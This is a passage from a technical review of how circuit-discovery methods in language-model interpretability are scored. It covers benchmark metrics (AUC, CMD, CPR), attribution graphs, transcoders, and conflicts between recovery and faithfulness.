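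Chance matters in a network this small. If the key contained 20 edges out of 1,000, the AUC of a random ranking would have a standard deviation of about 0.065, so a score of 0.44 would be unremarkable. Treating the edges as independent would give a similar uncertainty for a good method's AUC. Although the edges aren't independent, since they belong to one circuit, this estimate is a reasonable warning against reading much into the difference between 0.71 and 0.74.

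The two columns are also less directly comparable than they appear in the table, because they come from different networks, and a method might work well in one network and badly in another. Only a test that scores recovery and faithfulness on the same model can show whether a gap between the columns comes from the networks or from the difference between recovery and faithfulness.

### More than one constructed model

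Existing evidence suggests that a different constructed network could reverse the order of the methods. EAP came last on the InterpBench models, well behind EAP-IG, but on MIB's model it is slightly ahead of EAP-IG (inputs). MIB's AUC scores alone give no reason to run the extra gradient steps that EAP-IG (inputs) requires.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, give a better idea of how much scores vary. They computed edge-level AUCs from ten circuit sizes, but on 16 constructed networks. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, is the only one in this report that learns from labelled circuits. They trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, on constructed models whose circuits were labelled, then used it to score the edges of models it had not seen.

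The version they selected had a median AUC of 0.946, and the middle half of the 16 cases fell between 0.841 and 0.980. That range of 0.14 is wider than the one in MIB's column, where every method except exact patching lies between 0.71 and 0.81. Testing a method on a single model from such a collection could therefore make it look mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on the model.

Most of the graph network's success comes from the features of each edge, such as its activations and gradients, rather than from the graph. When Tan and colleagues removed the steps that pass information between connected edges, the median dropped only to 0.926. The network may have partly learned what a circuit looks like after this particular kind of training, which would not help with GPT-2. However, Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, an existing method that needs no labelled circuits, and it had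 a median of 0.950 on the same cases.

They limit their conclusions to constructed models and note that there is no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real model. MIB can therefore check whether a method found the right edges in only one column, which covers a single artificial network, and not in the columns for real language models.

### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

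The organisers of BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on the inner workings of language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered a total of eight methods in the circuit track. Every method built on existing search methods or changed how a circuit is assembled from edge scores.

*Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines methods in three ways. The parallel ensemble averages the edge scores of EAP, EAP-IG (inputs) and EAP-IG (activations). This plain average worked better than weighted averages, maximums or minimums. The sequential ensemble runs EAP-IG (inputs) first and uses its scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

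In *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept EAP-IG's edge scores but changed how they selected edges for the circuit. They found that some edges score positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so they resampled the training prompts many times and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also combined the two usual rankings, taking a fixed proportion of the circuit from the top positive edges and the rest by absolute score. Finally, they replaced greedy selection with integer linear programming, which chooses all the edges together to maximize their total score.

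The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored complete paths from the embeddings to the logits. Patching an edge affects every path that runs through it. Their method, called isolating path effects, is meant to change one path without affecting the others.

The next table compares the best entry with the best baseline for each combination of model and task that any team attempted. The baselines are those that Arad and colleagues list beside the entries. No team attempted Llama-3.1 on ARC.

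| Task and model | CMD, baseline | CMD, entry | CPR, baseline | CPR, entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
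| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.70 | 1.63 |

On CMD, the entries won three combinations, each by 0.01, tied two and lost four. EAP-IG left little room for improvement, since it already scored 0.03 or less on most of the IOI and arithmetic tasks. The private test for multiple choice has 50 prompts, so a difference of 0.01 there is probably noise. On CPR, the entries won five of the nine combinations, some by a clear margin.

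On some tasks, Arad and colleagues' results don't support their claim that all submissions scored better than or about as well as the strongest baselines. The path method had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.57 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, compared with 0.15 for plain EAP and 0.72 for a random ranking. The edge-selection entry had a CMD of 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on multiple choice, five times the best baseline's. The results better support their other conclusion, that there is no clear winner and the best method depends on the metric.

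Mondorf and colleagues report that their hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR and the lowest CMD on the leaderboard. They submitted it for IOI with GPT-2 Small, IOI with Qwen-2.5, and multiple choice with Qwen-2.5. It has the highest average CPR across these three, but its average CMD is 0.03, the same as that of EAP-IG (activations), which needs far less computation. Arad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare running times.

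None of the eight methods has a score on the constructed model. The competition therefore produced no new evidence about recovery, even though the benchmark includes a test for it.

### What a very high CPR means

A CPR of 2.43 is hard to reconcile with the idea that a circuit explains the model. The full model contributes 0.25 of it, so the hybrid's smaller circuits must have an average faithfulness of about 2.9, weighted by size. On average, then, they favor the right name nearly three times as strongly as GPT-2 Small does, measured from the empty circuit. These circuits show which edges help the model with IOI, but they behave very differently from GPT-2 Small.

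Scores on the leaderboard have since risen much further. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that their method, Matryoshka Attribution, ranked first with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. By the same arithmetic, this means that the circuits smaller than the full model have an average faithfulness of about 7.

Matryoshka Attribution learns one score for each component or edge by gradient descent. At every training step it picks a circuit size at random, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring parts, and blends corrupted activations into the rest. It then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. This produces a single ranking that has to work at every size, so the method doesn't need a separate training run for each size, as subnetwork probing does.

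The training draws all circuit sizes with equal probability, so it raises the logit difference averaged evenly over sizes, which is the same as CPR apart from scaling. The method would therefore be expected to beat searches that estimate the effect of one edge at a time. Its score shows that gradient descent is very good at maximising CPR, but not whether the winning circuits explain the model. Arora and colleagues themselves list two flaws in the metric. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so overshooting at some sizes can hide failure at others, and large circuits dominate the total.

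The results are very different under CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the released Matryoshka circuits on MIB's public test set, alongside their own method, JuntaLearner, which learns to pick out sets of components that do the most damage when patched together. They added up 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution 1.0, or average CMDs of 0.24 and 0.92. Random edge rankings average about 0.72 on the private set, so by this measure Matryoshka Attribution, the leaderboard's top method, returns circuits that are further from the model's behaviour than circuits chosen at random.

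That is a harsh way to judge a method trained to push the logit difference as high as possible. The Matryoshka circuits also had an advantage at small sizes, where their faithfulness rose earlier than JuntaLearner's. But CPR and CMD are supposed to measure the same search in two ways, and here the method comes first by a wide margin on CPR and below chance on CMD.

Researchers can also choose which of the two scores to report. *Matryoshka attribution* uses CPR as its main measure, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for its own method on the Llama-3.1 tasks. A reader who knew only one score could easily misjudge how a method behaves.

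Both of the newer papers propose replacements that give small circuits more weight. Arora and colleagues measure how often the circuit prefers the right answer to the wrong one, so a circuit gets no extra credit for a stronger preference. They also space the sizes logarithmically, which gives the six smallest sizes 62 percent of the weight, compared with 7.4 percent in CPR. Matryoshka Attribution is either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it on this measure, whereas it leads by much more on CPR.

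Vaidyanathan and colleagues cap faithfulness at 1 and use a logarithmic scale. They illustrate the effect with two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first curve starts to rise with the smallest circuits. The second stays at zero until the circuit has about 1 percent of the components, then rises above 1. The second curve has a better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the first scores higher on the capped measure (0.76 against 0.59).

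## How attribution graphs are tested

The searches scored so far select from a model's own heads, MLP layers and connections. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, whose nodes are mostly learned features, such as one that becomes active on the word "Digital". Each graph covers a single prompt. No published study appears to give an attribution graph a ROC score against a hand-found circuit. Researchers instead test whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions, and they have compared a few graphs with mechanisms they already knew.

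### From MLP layers to features

A single neuron in an MLP layer often responds to many unrelated things, so circuits made of neurons are hard to interpret. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to imitate the MLP layer using units that are easier to understand. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

z = ReLU( W_enc · x + b_enc )

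TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

where x is the layer's input and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Training reduces the squared difference between TC(x) and the layer's real output, with a penalty on activation so that only a few features are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

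Putting the transcoder in place of every MLP layer gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best one chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. (The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident.) That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement separately for each prompt:

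1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and the transcoder's error at every layer.
2. Run the replacement with those patterns and factors held fixed, and add each error back as a constant. The output now matches the original exactly.
3. Make a node for every token embedding, active feature, error and likely output token.
4. Compute the direct effect of each node on each later one.
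5. Prune the graph.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the computation between one feature and the next is linear. The value of the edge from feature s to feature t is therefore the activation of s times a weight, and the total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. If t has three incoming edges with values 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3, its total input is 2.0.

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the weights into each node sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence, which removes about nine tenths of the nodes. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, this leaves 55 nodes.

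### What a conversion to the IOI key would need

Attention heads are not nodes in these graphs. An edge from "Mary" to the logit for "Mary" adds up every direct route between them, through any head. It therefore combines the opposing effects of the name movers and the negative name movers, which partly cancel.

The fixed attention patterns are a bigger obstacle. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads change which tokens the name mover heads attend to. A graph with fixed attention can show that a head copied "Mary", but not why it attended to "Mary" instead of "John". Ameisen and colleagues describe the same failure on a simpler prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it follows "Aunt".

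An attribution graph with fixed attention could recover at most 48 percent of the 1,041-edge IOI answer key. Applying the rules behind the answer key gives 493 edges that enter a head's query or key and 52 that leave one, and the graph can contain none of these 545 edges. With pessimistic steps, its AUC could not exceed 0.48 even if it made no other mistake. Putting the missing edges in random order would raise that limit to about 0.74.

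An attribution graph also has no corrupted prompt. Its edges measure each feature's contribution compared with the feature being inactive, so the graph includes features that make the model expect a name at all, which the IOI key should leave out. A fair conversion would therefore need several steps:

1. Make graphs for many IOI prompts and their corrupted versions, and subtract one from the other.
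2. Split each edge into its separate routes through the heads, and credit every edge of the answer key that lies on a route. For example, a route from "Mary" through head 9.9 counts towards the edge into that head's value input and the edge from the head to the logits.
3. Assign each feature and error to an MLP layer. This is simple if every layer has its own transcoder. But a cross-layer feature that reads at layer 3 and helps rebuild the output of layer 7 has no equivalent in the key, where that output depends on layer 7's input.
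4. Remove the query and key edges from the answer key, or add a method that explains attention.
5. Rank the edges by the absolute size of their average score, and compute the ROC curve.

Removing the query and key edges would leave 496 edges, 402 of which begin or end at an MLP layer, so the shortened answer key would depend on MLP layers even more than the original does. It would also lose all 52 edges from the S-inhibition heads to the three classes of name movers, so it could test how the model copies a name but not how it chooses one.

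Later research offers ways to keep those edges. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both are sums of contributions from earlier parts of the model, so the score splits into terms for pairs of features. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use these terms to explain attention patterns and add the results to attribution graphs. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify the low-dimensional signals that cause heads to attend to particular tokens. Either method might allow an edge-by-edge comparison with the known IOI circuit, but neither seems to have a published ROC score for it.

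The Docstring key would be an even worse fit, because that model has no MLP layers for a transcoder to replace. Greater-Than is the most suitable of the three because it depends heavily on MLP layers.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of an attribution graph depends on its error terms. Checking that an unpruned graph reproduces the model's answer would be uninformative, because the error terms force the output to match. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors.

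If every node gets 80 percent of its input from features or tokens and 20 percent from errors, the completeness score is 0.8 however long the paths are, but the replacement score falls as paths get longer. It is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, when every path has two steps, and 0.41 when every path has four.

The table gives the scores for one example prompt, and average path lengths for another.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
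|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The difference in path length could explain almost all of the gap in replacement scores. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40. This is only a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that a high replacement score mostly reflects short paths. Short paths are good if the model really takes few steps, but they also raise the score when the transcoder has wrongly skipped some of the model's steps.

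Low scores are easier to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Errors also matter in related methods. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes circuits of sparse autoencoder features in which removing the errors severely disrupted the model. Those circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21 at the size researchers actually interpreted.

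### Interventions on features

A graph also predicts the effect of changing a feature in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in each graph and recording the change in later features. The Spearman correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the feature pairs. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct edges to the output did.

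This is good evidence that the graphs are informative about the model, and the test covers whole graphs rather than selected examples. But it is less demanding than it sounds, because the experiments keep attention patterns fixed at their original values, just as the graph does. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this nearly guarantees the predicted direct effect of one feature on another, so the experiments mainly test whether the later, indirect effects also occur. Fixing attention also blocks any effect a feature has on the answer by changing where a name mover attends, so the test can't detect the omission that matters most for IOI.

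A broader test applied the same disturbance to the original model and the corrected replacement, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

The case studies mostly agree with the graphs. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the path for approximate size mostly intact. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

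The researchers also made choices in these case studies that make agreement more likely. They grouped similar features by hand, often set the features' activations to the negative of their original values instead of zero, and typically used the range of layers with the largest effect. They describe the resulting validation as "very coarse".

Dunefsky and colleagues tried to avoid such choices with blind case studies. They picked random features in GPT-2 Small and used each feature's circuit to infer what it responds to, without looking at the text that activates it. One circuit led back to surnames, years, an opening bracket and a semicolon. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between citations, and the text that activates it confirmed the guess. This kind of test is harder to influence by accident, but it checks what the feature responds to rather than whether every edge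 in its circuit is right.

### Comparisons with Greater-Than and IOI

Dunefsky and colleagues also applied transcoders to the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 Small. On one prompt, the most important paths ran through features in MLP layer 10, which received information from earlier features through head 9.1. MLP layer 10 and head 9.1 are both in the circuit found by hand. The layer 10 features that varied most across all 100 possible start years were strongly connected, through the same head, to first-layer features for two-digit numbers.

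To compare features with neurons, they kept only the top k of either in layer 10, set the rest to zero, and measured the model's preference for valid years. When k was below 24, features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because this feature raises all years about equally. Removing it solved the problem, but someone studying an unknown behaviour might not know which feature to remove. Even the full transcoder did not restore the original model's full performance.

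The second comparison comes from *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and made an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 features with the largest effects and tested how they respond to other start years.

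Some features resembled the neurons that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, but others did not:

- The top feature for the answer "18" favours late years almost regardless of the start year. It can promote 62 even after a start year of 90.
- One feature has an effect only when the start year is between 06 and 14, and another only when it is 11.
- One feature promotes small numbers, which often makes the right answers less likely.
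- One feature promotes even numbers after an odd start year. It also responds to text such as "pros and cons", where an opposite is about to follow.

These features could be real parts of the mechanism that the earlier study missed, or products of how the transcoder divides up the computation. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might remove some of the irrelevant ones. Ablating each feature in the original model would also help, because the comparison relies on estimated effects on the output. The comparison covers only features at the last position, so it does not test how the year gets there from earlier in the prompt.

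Neither comparison gives the number of edges the graph recovered out of the 262 in the Greater-Than key. Dunefsky and colleagues found one of the hand-found heads and one of the MLP layers on the main path. This is encouraging, but agreement on the most prominent components is a much easier standard than the one used to score ACDC and EAP.

There is even less evidence for IOI. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and other groups have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, and open-source tools can now produce them. But none of the published IOI comparisons found for such graphs scores them against the 26 known heads.

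Feature methods designed for attention have revealed more about IOI. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traces parts of the circuit by following the signals between attention heads, and finds redundant paths that earlier studies had not described. Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on attention outputs concluded that the model tracks whether a name comes before or after "and", not the name's position as such. An edge-level answer key can't include this finding, because it changes the account of what an edge carries but not which edges belong to the circuit.

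### Toy models with a known mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs by a different method from the layer's own. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two ReLU neurons per input. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly the same solution as the layer.

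Olah then made 5 percent of the training data a single repeated input whose first three values are 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this input and produces all three outputs. The penalty on activation encourages this because it is smaller for one active feature than for three. In the real layer, each output depends only on its own input. The extra feature instead links all three inputs to all three outputs, so six of its nine links are wrong even though the output is right.

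The memorised feature disappeared when the training loss included a term comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input, although other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents all of these results as preliminary, but they are a clear example of why low reconstruction error is not enough.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. The test model has four inputs and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second layer combines them. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder learned to compute the answer directly from the inputs. It had no active features in the second layer, although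 the real model fails without that layer. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

The cross-layer transcoder's output was perfect on all 16 possible inputs. Its graph would therefore have no errors and would score 1 on both completeness and replacement, even though it omits half of the mechanism. The training objective encourages this shortcut because an active feature can write to more layers with little increase in the penalty. The penalty depends on the size of the feature's combined decoder vector, which grows only by a factor of √N if the feature writes equally strongly to N layers. Using N separate features would multiply the penalty by about N.

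With 16 possible inputs, a transcoder can easily memorise every case, but a language model's transcoder can't do that for all text. The evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had about the same number in every layer. This fits the explanation, but without a known circuit it can't show which kind of transcoder is closer to what GPT-2 does.

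Using the model's own neurons avoids both problems because there is no replacement model that could learn the wrong method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and traces circuits through those neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than transcoders on reconstruction and interpretability, so there may be a trade-off between units that are easy to understand and units that the model certainly has.

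### Scoring a circuit for one prompt

Single prompts make faithfulness hard to measure even for circuits made of ordinary attention heads and MLP layers. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) search for such circuits with EAP-IG and find that the usual faithfulness score is unreliable, because it divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted results, which can be tiny for a single question. On one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and the circuit 0.10, which gives a faithfulness of 2.15.

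They propose normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF). With f for ordinary faithfulness, it is

NDF = 1 − min( | 1 − f | , 1 )

A circuit that matches the model scores 1, and overshooting lowers the score as much as falling short by the same amount. The marketing circuit scores 0. The cap also keeps one extreme prompt from dominating an average.

On IOI in GPT-2 Small, circuits of 1,000 edges found from a single prompt recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit of the same size found from many prompts recovered about 65 percent of the overall performance. Part of the gap may arise because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an overall figure. Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and interactions between edges. An edge that gets a high score by accident on one prompt tends to rank lower when scores are averaged over many prompts.

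One solution is to search on several paraphrases of a prompt and keep the circuit that works best on the original. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, circuits with 1.3 percent of the model's edges recovered about 60 percent of its performance on a question. Without the paraphrases, EAP-IG needed about 26 percent of the edges to beat a random selection on the astronomy questions. The improvement is large, but choosing the best of many candidates on one prompt also makes it more likely that the chosen circuit did well by chance.

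NDF could also test a pruned attribution graph. Researchers would give the removed features their activations from a corrupted prompt, run the rest, and compare the output with the original model's. They would have to corrupt the error terms as well. Otherwise those terms would keep supplying information from the clean prompt, and the test would overstate how much of the computation the graph explains.

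## When recovery and faithfulness disagree

Researchers judge a discovered circuit by recovery, which is how closely it matches a reference circuit, and by faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour. A circuit identical to a correct reference should do well on both. Most discovered circuits match the reference only in part, and then one score can be a poor predictor of the other.

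### Moderate overlap

Hanna and colleagues developed EAP-IG after noticing that some of EAP's circuits barely worked, even though they had many nodes in common with hand-found ones. The worst case was subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet" needs a plural verb. EAP's circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and the rest of the circuit can't work without it. EAP had also selected many heads with no incoming edges, and pruning these from the circuits of 100 and 200 edges left nothing. Missing the MLP edge would barely lower an overlap score, because the score gives every edge the same weight.

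A circuit's faithfulness also depends on which part of the edge ranking is accurate. Over all edges, EAP's ranking agreed better with exact patching than EAP-IG's did. EAP-IG's ranking agreed better only on roughly the top 50 edges, yet its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks.

Hanna and colleagues then took the smallest circuit with at least 85 percent faithfulness for each of nine tasks and ran it on the other eight. They measured overlap as the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. However, most pairs of tasks had little in common, and their circuits failed on each other's tasks. Such pairs are easy to tell apart from close variants of a single task, so the high correlation doesn't by itself show that overlap is a good substitute for faithfulness.

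A moderate overlap between two circuits does not reliably predict whether each will work on the other's task. In one task, the model names the country of a capital city. In another, it names the category of a word, so that "diamonds, and other" leads to "gems". The circuits for these tasks had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two variants of Greater-Than had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other variant.

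Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't reflect a difference like the one between 0.61 and 0.2. If a circuit of 58 nodes lies entirely inside a circuit of 100, their overlap is 0.58, even though the smaller circuit lacks 42 of the larger one's nodes and the larger lacks none of the smaller one's. The category circuit was in fact much larger than the others.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about scoring a search method, because it compares circuits for different tasks. EAP's failures on subject–verb agreement are more direct evidence, as is a result from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* about the edges that ACDC selected in all five of the paper's word-frequency conditions. These edges are the strongest candidates for any reference circuit for that task. When run alone, they recovered 71 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14 percent in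 the largest.

The opposite failure, in which a circuit is faithful but has the "wrong" edges, also occurs in networks small enough to search completely. Méloux and colleagues, whose work the same paper reviews, listed every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions. Many different circuits reproduced a network's output without error, and the number of such circuits grew quickly with network size.

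### Six methods on the IOI heads

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (July 2026) measured overlap and faithfulness on the same network, whereas MIB's AUC and CMD come from different networks. Their paper, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduces CircuitKIT, a software library that runs many search methods through one interface. They ran six of its methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with whole heads and MLP layers as nodes. Each search used 256 prompts, a sparsity setting of 0.3 and a single random seed (42), and the evaluation used another 256 prompts.

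The table measures faithfulness in two ways: patching replaces activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones, and ablation replaces them with zeros. Recovery is the share of the 15 reference heads that appear among a method's 15 highest-scoring nodes.

| Method | Reference heads found | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 67% | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| EAP | 60% | 1.000 | 0.883 |
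| EAP-IG | 60% | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| IBCircuit | 33% | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 13% | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0% | 0.894 | 1.000 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that replaces the straight path between the two prompts with one that follows the model's gradients. It found the most reference heads but had the second-lowest ablation score, while contextual decomposition found none and had a perfect score.

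The type of ablation accounts for much of the conflict. Across the six methods, recovery has a rank correlation of 0.77 with patching faithfulness and −0.32 with ablation faithfulness. Six methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the contrast is plausible. Wang and colleagues did not use zero ablation to find the reference heads, so there is no reason to expect those heads to work best when the other heads are zeroed.

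Seth and colleagues describe contextual decomposition's circuit as faithful but different from the one in the literature. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they measured recovery on only the top 15 nodes and faithfulness on a much larger circuit. In their other experiments, a sparsity of 0.3 means keeping 70 percent of the nodes, which would be about 110 of GPT-2 Small's 156. A circuit that large would probably contain many of the reference heads, though not at the top of the ranking. A sample run elsewhere in the paper lists a circuit size of 46, which could be the number of nodes kept or removed. Even if 46 is the number kept, the circuit is about three times the size of the set used to measure recovery.

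The reference list also contains no MLP layers, and 12 of contextual decomposition's top 15 nodes were MLP layers, so it could have found at most three of the 15 reference heads. Three heads chosen at random would include none of them about 72 percent of the time, so a score of zero is weak evidence. The same method did very well when Hsu and colleagues scored it on attention heads alone. A better test of whether the circuit is really different would be to remove the 15 reference heads from it and see whether it still works.

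ACDC did badly on both standards and took 55 minutes, while the others took between 25 seconds and just over two minutes. Seth and colleagues attribute its poor results to the fixed number of nodes, because ACDC selects edges, and converting them into a set number of nodes discards much of what it found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this explanation. With edge-level circuits of equal size on the copying task, ACDC recovered 79 to 99 percent of the accuracy of the models above 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG recovered only 2 to 15 percent. In CircuitKIT's test, EAP-IG did better than ACDC.

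The table's results also call for caution because they come from a single seed. Seth and colleagues repeated the EAP-IG search on three samples of prompts, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.80 on average, but the table includes no such check for the other methods. In the sample run mentioned above, EAP-IG on the same model and task had an ablation score of 0.33, less than half the 0.698 in the table.

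### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Geng and colleagues ask whether a faithfulness score can pick the wrong circuit even when a better one is available. Larger circuits usually reproduce more behaviour, so they compare only circuits of equal size. Their 14 tasks are the three with familiar hand-found circuits, the acronym task in GPT-2 Small, and ten InterpBench models. Each circuit gets two scores:

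F = −(average KL divergence of the circuit's output from the model's, on 100 validation prompts)

Q = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model, on 100 other prompts

Higher is better for both Q and F. Because the circuit is supposed to reproduce the model, Q counts an answer as correct if it matches the model's, even when the model is wrong. Greater-Than is an exception, where Q is the share of answers that name a later year. Q always uses resampling, with replacement activations from three other prompts for each test prompt. F can use resampling, averages or zeros. Geng and colleagues call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher F has the lower Q.

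They first made circuits by swapping 1 to 75 percent of a reference circuit's components for components outside it. With resampling, F misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of pairs of these edited circuits on the four language-model tasks, and 0.7 to 16.3 percent on the InterpBench models. Since no search method produced these circuits, the errors must come from the evaluation.

Then they ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (subnetwork probing with a mask over edges) 30 times on every task, and cut each result to the size of the reference circuit. This gave 1,680 circuits, and they compared each one only with others from the same method and task. The table covers the four language-model tasks.

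| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros | Average loss in Q, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Under resampling, the overall rate stayed between 16 and 18 percent whether the score was KL divergence, the logit difference or the probability difference. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, the worse circuit did better on all three scores.

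These rates are high for a score that researchers use to choose between circuits, but most of the errors are small. The median loss under resampling was 0.67 percentage points, and the loss was five points or more for only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs. Most tasks have 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so 0.67 points is two answers. The order of many of these pairs could easily reverse on another 100 prompts, and in those cases the ranking by Q may be wrong rather than the ranking by F.

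The average Q of the circuits also shows how good the references are.

| Task | Reference | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.00% | 90.47% | 98.07% | 94.72% | 85.58% |
| Greater-Than | 99.67% | 95.79% | 99.70% | 98.69% | 99.79% |
| Docstring | 34.00% | 27.93% | 34.50% | 35.99% | 37.19% |
| Acronym | 87.67% | 84.26% | 83.00% | 85.50% | 33.12% |

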